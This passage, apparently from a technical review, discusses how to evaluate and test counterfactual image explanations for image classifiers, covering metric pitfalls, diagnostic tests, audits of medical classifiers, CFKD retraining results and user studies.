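| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
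| No restoration or L1 penalty | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 61.7% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| No locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Without smoothing, the search almost never changes the label, much like ACE on the same images. The locks greatly increase diversity but add only 3.5 points of gain. Removing the restoration and the L1 penalty lowers the dominant rate to 25.8%. The method then usually misses the background, even though nearly all its flips transfer, so a high non-adversarial rate doesn't guarantee that the counterfactuals show the main feature.

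The ablation covers only Square, whose images vary in just four ways. Smoothing is not always essential, since ACE has no smoothed copy and still changed almost every label on plain smiles.

### Does the score favour SCE?

SCE searches for counterfactuals on one distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate is measured on another. Both copies learn from the same outputs, and distillation is likely to preserve the classifier's broad trends better than its quirks. SCE therefore has an advantage over ACE, DiME and FastDiME, which search on the original network, in finding changes that also flip the second copy's prediction.

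The ablation weakens this objection. The version without a diffusion model still searched on the smoothed copy, yet only 41.4% of its flips transferred. ACE's 98.0% on plain smiles also shows that a method can score well without a copy. But the ablation doesn't establish how much smoothing raises the non-adversarial rate, because the version without smoothing changed too few labels. A fairer comparison would give ACE the same smoothed copy and test every method on networks trained from scratch. Those networks would need to be trained on the same biased data, because a faithful explanation that changed the tag would fail to transfer to a network that had never learned the tag.

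Gain avoids the problem because it involves no second copy. A simulated user who knows the right answers judges the counterfactuals, the classifier retrains using that feedback, and the final score is its accuracy on images without the planted correlation. SCE led in all four settings with a planted shortcut, but its margin over the next-best method ranged from 84 points on Square to about 6 on the tissue samples. Counterfactuals can evidently transfer between networks without being useful for repair. DiME had a usable yield of 41.5% on the tissue samples, but retraining with its images made the classifier slightly worse (a gain of −3.8%).

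Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) that a meaningless pattern will pass the non-adversarial test if it fools every network trained on the same data. If it also fools the network that measures attributes, it can score well on sparsity and diversity too. They think this happens on faces with SCE, which often paints masks and textures that no longer look like part of a face. To avoid relying on selected examples, they show every attempt by every method on 16 randomly drawn photographs.

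The 2025 paper presented similar images as a strength. SCE found two ways to make the classifier stop labelling a face as "smiling". One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black without touching the smile. The locks produced two different counterfactuals, but neither shows an ordinary change of expression.

The follow-up introduces DiDAE, a method that changes one feature at a time in an image's encoding and decodes the result with a diffusion model. In a test on blond hair with gender as the planted shortcut, it measures usable yield directly, counting the better of two attempts for each photograph. SCE's yield was 96.5% and DiDAE's was 58.9%, but DiDAE's gain was higher, at 35.5% against 23.4%. If gain is the better guide, usable yield ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

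In the follow-up, Bender and colleagues call gain immune to meaningless edits because the classifier learns nothing from them. This claim is too strong, because training on perturbed images with their original labels is a form of adversarial training and can change which features a network uses. They acknowledge that gain is coarse and depends on who or what judges the counterfactuals. In the run they compared, DiDAE's gain on blond hair was 32.7% when an automatic judge checked each image and 20.9% when a person labelled whole groups of images. The choice of judge made about as much difference as the choice between DiDAE and SCE.

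Gain also varied greatly between the two papers. On Square, DiME's rose from 9.3% in the first to an average of 69.1% in the second, and FastDiME's from −3.3% to 66.3%, while SCE's stayed above 90%. Differences in procedure may explain this, but a comparison based on only one of the papers would be unreliable. In the second, only 8.0% of DiME's attempts were usable, which supports the follow-up's remark that a few reasonable counterfactuals can repair a classifier on simple data. Bender and colleagues propose a blinded study in which people judge unfiltered counterfactuals from every method, because none of their automatic measures reliably distinguishes a meaningful edit from a pattern that fools several networks.

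## How to test a counterfactual explainer

A developer can rule out the common faults one at a time, even without a fully reliable score. The six tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

### Save, reload and reclassify

One test is to save the counterfactual image as a PNG, reload it and classify it again. The search for a counterfactual uses fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Saving the image rounds every value to the nearest level, which removes any change smaller than half a level. If the classifier gives the reloaded image the original image's label, the explanation depended on changes that an ordinary file can't store.

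In the earlier linear example, the smallest L2 change moved the 1,500 values with large weights by 4.3 levels and all the others by 0.4. Saving the image rounds these changes to 4 and 0, so the score rises by 2.35 instead of the 5 needed to change the label.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) applied this check to 20 tools for making adversarial images. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools. Eight of those fell by more than 50 percentage points, including one that fell from 100% to 10%. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that rounding most affects attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, because it can push the image back across. Many counterfactual searches also stop just past the boundary, but nobody appears to have published this test on counterfactual images.

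Passing the rounding test proves little, because invisible changes can also survive it. In the L∞ version of the same example, every pixel value moves by 0.8 of a level, which rounds up to 1 and leaves a speckle too faint to see.

### Run the generator without the classifier

The unguided run that helps with tuning also works as a test. A developer subtracts the unguided image, instead of the original photograph, from the guided one to remove the changes the generator makes on its own.

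A diffusion model can change an image substantially without guidance from the classifier. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME's diffusion model without guidance, the few faces whose labels changed differed from the originals by an average L1 distance of 0.0492, compared with 0.0430 with guidance. The comparison is rough because few unguided faces changed label and DiME also pulls its guided images towards the original. Still, the size of an edit alone can't show how much of it came from the classifier.

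The subtraction doesn't remove side effects of the guidance, such as make-up that the generator adds whenever it adds a smile. A method can also produce convincing differences between classes without using a classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) omits the classifier by design. It takes two sets of images, such as scans of patients and scans of healthy people, learns which features they share, and swaps only the features specific to each set. The results may describe the disease well, but they can't explain why a particular network labelled a scan as it did. An explainer whose guided and unguided images look alike has the same limitation.

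### Disturb the finished image

The next step is to add noise of two or three grey levels, crop a few pixels from the edges, or save the counterfactual image as a JPEG, and classify each version. *CONFEX* (2025), which deals with counterfactuals outside imaging, uses the term stability for a counterfactual's ability to keep its label under small changes. Labels that depend on hidden fine-grained patterns tend to revert to the original class. JPEG compression similarly destroyed the details that CycleGAN had hidden in its maps.

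Two published uses on images, described earlier, are the slight blur that Chowdhury and colleagues applied to Mirror-CFE's faces and the second clean-up that Jeanneret and colleagues applied to ACE's faces. The clean-up lowered the flip rate for age from 99.6% to 93.5%, almost the same drop as for smiles.

A visible, meaningful edit can also fail if it stops too close to the decision boundary. A version of DiME that stopped at the first label change flipped 97.3% of the labels, with an average target probability of 0.65. The full method flipped about as many, but with an average of 0.92. If an image fails, it is worth continuing the edit to a target probability of about 0.9 and testing again. A second failure suggests that fine detail is the cause. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) found a similar pattern when networks were retrained with a new random seed or one changed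 training example. Many counterfactuals stopped working, and distance from the original predicted poorly which ones would. The network's confidence and how slowly its output changed near the counterfactual were better predictors.

Real photographs of the target class need the same noise test, as a baseline. If the noise changes the classifier's label for 5% of them, a rate of 6% for a method's counterfactuals is no particular problem.

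### Repeat the search

Running the search with several random seeds shows which features recur. It also helps to run it on copies of the photograph shifted by one pixel or brightened by one level, to see how much the counterfactual changes when the input changes slightly. *CONFEX* calls this "sensitivity".

The published figures for images measure total variation, not recurring features. Jeanneret and colleagues computed the LPIPS distance between five counterfactuals of the same face and got 0.213 for DiME and 0.044 for DiVE, even though DiVE has a penalty meant to keep its explanations apart. ACE later scored 0.110. They consider a high distance a strength because diverse images can reveal several reasons for a label, but in the ACE paper they concede that part of DiME's variety comes from areas that should not change, such as the background. A high distance can therefore result from rich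 explanations or unstable ones, and telling which requires looking at what varies. Väth and colleagues wanted to include repeated runs in their evaluation but left them out because they would have taken too much computing time.

### Explain a classifier that has learned nothing

If an explainer's pictures barely change when the classifier changes, they hardly depend on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests for this in heat maps, after finding that people who judge by eye can prefer attractive pictures that have little to do with the model. The first test is to replace the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, which should change the explanations markedly. Guided Backpropagation, a popular heat-map method, kept tracing the same edges after all the weights were random. The second test is to train the network on shuffled labels,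 after which the explanations should no longer pick out features of the real classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both tests.

Two studies applied the first test to altered images and judged the results by eye, and both methods passed. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) edited a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, towards several bird classes. As more layers became random, the edits drifted towards seemingly arbitrary targets and finally stopped, because the penalty on changing the image outweighed everything else. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), the areas highlighted by the perturbations spread from the objects to any strongly textured region, then mostly disappeared.

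Väth and colleagues measured how much DVCE's robust helper contributed to the edits for their untrained network. Five trained classifiers recognised the target class in 14% to 23% of the images made with the helper, and in 0% to 4% of those made without it. Much of the visible change would apparently have happened with any classifier. The images for the untrained network had an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.26 with the helper and 0.22 without it, compared with 0.29 to 0.38 for the trained networks.

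### Plant a cue

The last test is to train a classifier on images with a known cue and see whether the explainer finds it. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses FakeMNIST, a dataset in which each handwritten digit has a random label and a dot in a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner marks that label. The digit carries no information about the label, so FakeMNIST also comes close to a shuffled-label test.

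The comparison covers a pixel search based on Wachter and colleagues' objective, Van Looveren and Klaise's search, which uses an autoencoder to steer towards typical examples of the target class, and an invertible network that serves as both classifier and generator. The last column gives the share of images whose predicted class changed that a second classifier labelled the same way as the first.

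| Method | Flip rate | Change (L1 + L2) | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 68.1% | 11.6 | 88.3% |
| Autoencoder-guided search | 84.1% | 47.4 | 55.5% |
| Invertible network | 100% | 6.8 | 99.98% |

Only the invertible network left the digits unchanged. However, it was used to explain its own decisions, while the other two methods explained those of an ordinary network, so part of the difference in results may come from the classifiers.

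A classifier trained on images with a planted cue may also rely on other features. A network trained on FakeMNIST, for example, may respond faintly to some digit pixels, and a search that exploits them would reveal a real dependence. Before blaming the explainer, a developer should change only the cue in some unedited images and count how often the predicted label changes with it. On the Square images, where the classifier does rely on the background, Bender and colleagues measured dominant rates of 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME, compared with 104% for their SCE.

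Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted cues once symmetrically across the classes and once asymmetrically. They kept the correlation between cue and label in the validation images, as would happen in practice. For testing an explainer, it also helps to hold out images in which cue and label are unrelated, and to plant both a small local cue, such as a dot in the corner, and one that covers the whole image, such as a tint, because a method that finds the dot may still miss the tint.

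### How a bad explanation can score well

According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for scoring counterfactuals beyond checking validity, and many methods optimise the same criteria that their inventors then report. A poor counterfactual can do well on any one of the usual scores.

| Score | What it measures | What can score well |
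|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of images that receive the target label | Adversarial perturbations |
| FID | Difference in statistics between edited and original images | Barely changed images |
| sFID | The same, using different originals | Barely changed images, with a smaller advantage |
| LPIPS, L1 | Distance from the original | Invisible perturbations |
| MNAC | Average number of attributes changed | Edits that hide a correlated feature the classifier uses |
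| COUT | How early the label changes as the most altered pixels go in | A few adversarial pixels |
| IM1, IM2 | How well autoencoders rebuild the image | Faint changes, nearly blank images |

Even the flip rate depends on how a flip is defined. Hvilshøj and colleagues' printed formula counts any change of label, although their text refers to the target class. For SimCLR, one of the networks Väth and colleagues explained, 45% of the images received the target label and almost none kept the original, so about 55% received a third label. The printed formula would have given a flip rate of nearly 100%. When ranking features in their 2026 follow-up, Bender and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts a flip only if the feature they meant to edit has measurably changed.

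To reduce FID's bias towards barely changed images, Jeanneret and colleagues proposed sFID, which splits the photographs in two, compares the counterfactuals of one half with the originals of the other, and averages the results over ten such splits. Using sFID instead of FID can reverse a ranking. For the age of celebrity faces, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports a better FID for ACE than for DiME (9.7 against 17.8) but a worse sFID (34.0 against 26.5). An unedited photograph still does well on sFID because it is a real photograph. Comparing counterfactuals with real images of the target class, as Augustin and colleagues did, reduces this problem further. FID also depends on sample size. DiME's FID for smiles was 3.17 in its main test and 50.2 on a small subset.

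Pixel distances can mislead. Hvilshøj and colleagues show an image of a 7 with two counterfactuals for the class "9". The one that still looks like a 7 scores about ten times better on pixel distance than the one that looks like a 9.

MNAC uses a separate network to count how many facial attributes an edit changes, and fewer is supposedly better. Jeanneret and colleagues object that if a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, an explainer that reveals them all gets a worse score than one that shows only the main one. Their alternative, correlation difference, is

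$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_a\bigl|c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\bigr|$$

where $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between their changes in the counterfactuals. DiME's lead over DiVE shrank from 3.72 against 4.63 on MNAC to 2.30 against 2.36 on this measure. But the reference is the dataset, not the classifier. A generator that habitually adds make-up to smiling faces would score well even if the classifier ignored make-up.

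To compute COUT, one copies pixels from the counterfactual into the original, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the class probabilities. The score is the area under the target class's curve minus the area under the original class's. If the classifier switches abruptly and completely after a tenth of the pixels, COUT is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8; after nine tenths, it is −0.8. The partly copied images look like neither the original nor the counterfactual. Results also vary between papers. For age on the same face dataset, Jeanneret and colleagues report 0.56 for DiME and at most 0.53 for ACE, while *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reports −0.33 for DiME and 0.06 for ACE.

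Van Looveren and Klaise proposed IM1 and IM2 in 2019. With $\mathrm{AE}_p$ and $\mathrm{AE}_q$ for autoencoders trained on the original and the target class, and $\mathrm{AE}$ for one trained on everything, they are

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_q(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_p(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_q(x')-\mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and lower is better. Hvilshøj and colleagues found an almost black image with a better IM2 than a readable 8. Rescaling the pixels from the range −0.5 to 0.5 to the range 0 to 1 raised the IM2 of the same counterfactuals by a factor of between three and nine, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. On faces with and without make-up, IM1 was 0.99 for Van Looveren and Klaise's method and 1.03 for the invertible network, a slight lead for the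 former. A second classifier agreed with 33% of the former's flips and 90% of the latter's. Autoencoders for such similar classes probably rebuild either kind of face equally well, which would keep the ratio near 1 whatever the edit.

### Second opinions from other networks

Because faint perturbations often change the output of only one network, Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend pairing FID with a score based on other classifiers. Their oracle score is the agreement rate in the FakeMNIST table. Their label variation score measures how much the outputs of separate attribute classifiers change. For example, adding make-up may reasonably affect the output for "lipstick" but not for "smiling". The label variation score works only for attributes that someone has labelled.

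Väth and colleagues reject the oracle score, which counts how often a second network agrees with the classifier being explained, because both can agree on a wrong class. They instead count how often the second network chooses the target class. ConvNeXt, an ordinary classifier with 87.8% accuracy, gave the target label to 95% of the counterfactual images made for it, but four other networks did so for only 28%, 36%, 40% and 54%. The percentage depends heavily on the second network, though the ranking of explanation methods may not. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) rescored every image with six independent evaluators of varying quality and got nearly the same ranking each time, with a rank correlation of 0.949.

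A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is bad, since a counterfactual that faithfully shows one classifier's quirk shouldn't change other networks' predictions. Väth and colleagues interpret their low figures as a reason to trust the classifiers less. The non-adversarial rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Adding more scores may not help either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that larger sets of metrics predicted users' judgements no better, and often worse.

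### Count the failures

Papers usually calculate realism and closeness only for images that changed label, as *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) and *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) both do for FID, a measure of realism. A method that succeeds only on easy images can therefore look good. The DiVE paper did not report the method's flip rate, so Jeanneret and colleagues reran DiVE and found that it changed the smile label for only 44.6% of images. More search steps raised this to 92.0%, but FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8, and the share of faces that a recognition network still matched to the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%.

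Väth and colleagues argue for evaluating whole sets of images, including failures, because hand-picked examples and small user studies can't show how often a method works. They took 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and edited each one towards 11 target classes, for seven classifiers and four versions of the method. This produced 92,400 images and took about two days on four graphics processors. They recommend reporting the flip rate, LPIPS, FID and the share of edited images that other networks classify as the target.

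The main results use the most natural target for each class, such as leopard for a cheetah. With the other ten targets, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell from 95% to 72%, and the share of its counterfactuals that Swin, another accurate network, classified as the target fell from 54% to 23%. Examples that use only the most natural targets would not have revealed these drops.

In this invented example, methods A and B each edit the same 100 photographs. A flips the labels of 40, all of them easy. B flips those 40 and another 55 that need larger changes. When a method fails to flip a label, the user must instead use a real photograph of the target class, at an assumed LPIPS distance of 0.50 from the original.

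| Invented example | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 40 | 95 |
| Average LPIPS, each method's own flips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average LPIPS, the 40 photographs both flipped | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average LPIPS, all 100, with failures at 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

A ranks first in the usual comparison (second row), which excludes unflipped images. B ranks first when those images are included, and also on the photographs that both methods flipped. The score assigned to a failed flip is a judgement, so it is best to report it with the flip rate.

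### From symptom to remedy

| What the output looks like | Likely cause | Deciding test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole picture | Adversarial perturbation of an ordinary classifier | Add noise or compress, then reclassify | Search through a generator instead of in pixels |
| Speckle of bright or coloured dots | L1 penalty in a pixel search | Smooth out the dots and reclassify | Edit regions, or use L1.5 with a robust classifier |
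| Blur | Autoencoder that loses fine detail | Reconstruct the original without guidance | Use a better autoencoder, or lower the realism weight |
| Seam around a patch | Hard edge of a mask or pasted region | Fill the same region without guidance and reclassify | Blend the edge, then check the label again |
| Class texture everywhere | Guidance that is too strong or continues after the flip, or a robust helper | Inspect the first flipped image, then repeat with a randomised classifier | Stop earlier or lower the classifier weight |
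| No visible change, label flipped | Tiny change, or an original close to the boundary | Save as an 8-bit file and reclassify | Continue to a higher target probability through a generator |
| No visible change, label not flipped | Weak guidance, or a soft threshold that blocks every pixel | Set the distance penalties to zero and search again | Raise the classifier weight or the start step |
| Several attributes change at once | Entangled generator, or a classifier that uses them all | Change one attribute at a time and reclassify | Restrict the edit to one region or attribute |

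## What people have found and repaired with counterfactual images

Planted cues let a developer check an explainer against a known answer. Audits of medical classifiers are harder because nobody knows in advance which features the classifiers use, and only a doctor would notice some of the candidates.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin growths that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The audit used 889 ordinary clinical photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic ones, which are taken through a magnifying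 instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted Progressive Exaggeration and trained a separate generator for each classifier and each collection. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. In the original method, a second network compares each generated image with real images that receive the same score, so the generator may add features that merely accompany that score. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with real images of every score, so that training no longer rewards adding such features.

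For each photograph and each of the five classifiers, the generator made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible artefacts, and a photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs. The dermatologists then compared the two versions in each pair with each other, so any change that the generator makes to every image cancels out. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was labelled malignant. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, then mostly chose from a list based on those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

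Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the label towards "malignant", as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic photographs, a type of image it had never trained on. Most of the classifiers also responded to features that dermatologists use, such as the number of colours in a lesion.

The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. In dermoscopic photographs, hair was usually associated with "benign", and a lack of visible skin grooves helped push Scanoma towards "malignant". In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with "malignant", most often for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting, because the generator may change both together. Either could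 make the classifiers less reliable for people with dark skin.

Pinker surrounding skin was another frequent difference, and its effect was easy to test without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17.

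They also present this test as support for the other features, but a colour shift provides no evidence about hair or skin grooves, which need their own tests. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an earlier study in which researchers drew surgical marks on real skin and compared a classifier's output before and after. Photographing lesions before and after shaving would test the effect of hair in the same way.

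The dermatologists' counts also don't rank the features by importance. A change can have a large effect but be too subtle for anyone to notice, and the 192 photographs were ones that every generator handled well. Agreement with doctors doesn't show which classifier is best, either. When asked which version of a lesion looked more like melanoma, the dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma, although some of the other classifiers were more accurate.

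The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes the approach as a general framework for auditing models. Later work has moved from GANs to diffusion models. For example, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) uses a diffusion model to audit classifiers of cancer tissue.

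### Letters on a chest X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took the positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave reproduced this setup with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and 408 positive images from publications and websites.

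The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on images from other hospitals, so it lost about half its advantage over guessing.

To see what distinguished the two classes, DeGrave used a CycleGAN to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the edges of the images and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The CycleGAN had learned from the images without using the classifier. The classifier reliably gave the altered images the new label, but that doesn't show which change was responsible, especially since a CycleGAN can encode information in faint texture.

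DeGrave tested the letters with a simpler edit, swapping these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. The classifier's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from above 99.9% to 98.7%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size, and a test on a random sample of X-rays confirmed the effect.

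Removing this shortcut didn't repair the classifier. After DeGrave cropped the X-rays to their central 75%, which removed the letters, new classifiers did no better on images from other hospitals, probably because they had switched to other differences between the sources. Better-matched training data helped more. A classifier trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for one trained on about 20 times as many images from mismatched sources.

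Heat maps had also highlighted the letters, so this shortcut could have been found without counterfactuals. The pink tint in the skin photographs is better evidence that counterfactuals are useful, because a heat map can show where a classifier responds but not whether it responds to colour, texture or shape there.

### Retraining on the classifier's own mistakes

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual images to repair a classifier directly. It could be applied, for example, to a classifier that has learned to detect smiles from a watermark because most smiling faces in its training data have a bold watermark and most unsmiling faces have a faint one.

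1. An explainer makes counterfactuals for every training and validation image. For an unsmiling face, it may make the watermark bolder until the classifier's label changes to "smiling".
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another network, decides whether the true class has changed. This face still isn't smiling, so the teacher labels it "not smiling".
3. The counterfactuals whose true class stayed the same join the training data under their original label. The others are left out, because they usually resemble images that are already common.
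4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset, which now has more unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.

Developers can repeat the process and track feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the classifier stops using the watermark, its counterfactuals should show real smiles, and this share should rise. The gain score that Bender and colleagues used to compare SCE with other explainers comes from the same kind of retraining.

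Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods in their 2026 reproducibility study. Bender co-invented CFKD and SCE, the explainer CFKD used here, so the study isn't an independent test of either.

The other methods need group labels, which indicate whether each image contains the shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups that the classifier performs worst on. DFR retrains only the final layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

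Four of the five datasets have a planted or strengthened shortcut: background brightness in Squares, a watermark in classifying smiles, gender in classifying blond hair, and the colour cast of a hospital's slides in Camelyon17. The fifth, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. Its classes are stages of growth, and size is a natural shortcut.

Apart from Follicles, each dataset has only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have the usual value of the shortcut, which leaves two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the shortcut's values, so only one group is rare. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images.

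The table gives the uncorrected classifier's average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut, and the change in percentage points after each method. The other methods had the correct group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected accuracy | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +43.4 | +28.5 | +27.5 | +10.2 | +1.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +23.4 | +24.3 | +17.1 | +9.0 | +5.8 |
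| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +28.3 | +17.4 | +14.6 | +5.0 | +6.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | +27.2 | +21.1 | +6.2 | +4.6 | −1.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +6.4 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +11.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +23.4 | +26.0 | +16.8 | +17.3 | +7.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 0.0 | −0.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +6.4 |
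| Follicles | 72.5% | +11.4 | +7.3 | +4.1 | +6.7 | +10.2 |
| Average | 64.7% | +19.4 | +14.3 | +10.6 | +6.6 | +4.2 |

CFKD ranked first on six of the nine datasets. Its best result was on symmetric Squares, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 1.8% to 88.3%. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it gained nothing on average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. SCE also had difficulty changing labels on tissue images in its own evaluation, and CFKD can correct only the mistakes its explainer reveals.

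Differences of a point or two are weak evidence, because Delzer and Bender trained one starting classifier per dataset and the Follicles test set has only about 150 images.

In practice, the group labels may be unknown. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried to infer them by clustering heat maps with a method called SpRAy, which produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With the inferred labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on symmetric smiles fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On Follicles it fell to 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected classifier's. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results stayed the same.

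The method needs a teacher, and in this study the teacher was a network trained on a version of the data without the shortcut. A developer who had such a network could use it as the classifier, but here it stood in for a human expert. An expert would have to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, which would take more than five and a half hours at five seconds per counterfactual. A person may also find some of the images harder to judge than the network did, particularly if SCE has distorted them.

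The small validation sets disadvantaged the other methods. Their settings were chosen by average accuracy across the four groups, and with two images in a rare group, one mistake lowers this average by 12.5 percentage points. For RR-ClArC on symmetric smiles, another setting would have done about as well with the inferred labels as with the correct ones, but the validation images led to a worse choice. CFKD's settings were chosen by feedback accuracy, which is based on hundreds of judgements.

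Two of the methods also ran under unfavourable conditions. DFR works best with images that the classifier hasn't seen, but here it usually had 32 training images that the classifier already labelled correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. Delzer and Bender chose these conditions so that every method would start from the same classifier and data, and they acknowledge that the choice probably weakened DFR.

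CFKD required more computation than the other methods. It is also hard to extend to many classes, because each image would need counterfactuals for every other class. Its most distinctive advantage is that it can work when a rare group has no images, since the explainer can create them. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which it did so.

### Whether people understand the classifier better

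In the audits, experts studied hundreds of images and then checked their suspicions. Most users see a few explanations and form an impression that may be wrong.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested such impressions with 240 participants. They generated pictures of invented animals and controlled how strongly each attribute, such as colour, was linked to the class. This let them measure which attributes the classifier used and ask participants to identify them. Some participants saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, some saw explanations based on concepts within the classifier, and others saw only example pictures with the classifier's predictions.

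The examples worked better than the concept-based explanations. The counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately than the examples did, but the two performed about equally well overall. Example pictures take almost no effort to produce, so a counterfactual method should outperform them before anyone claims it improves understanding.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a more favourable result with a weaker comparison. They showed people without medical training explanations of a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Counterfactual images gave them a better understanding of the classifier, and more satisfaction and trust, than LIME or LRP heat maps did. The two studies are compatible, because heat maps may be less informative than examples.

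Explanations that increase trust are useful only if they increase it more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) examined this with a method that uses an autoencoder to strengthen or weaken the features behind a prediction in a chest X-ray. Two radiologists used either the altered images or heat maps to rate their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, on a five-point scale.

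Compared with heat maps, the counterfactuals raised confidence by 0.15 points for correct predictions (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for wrong ones (standard deviation 1.06, p = 0.57). Both effects are small. To help radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones, counterfactuals would have to raise confidence more for the correct ones, and the difference here, 0.11 points, could easily be due to chance. The p-values are consistent with about 240 ratings of each kind, and if those ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09. The study therefore doesn't establish that counterfactuals help in this way, and it has only two participants.

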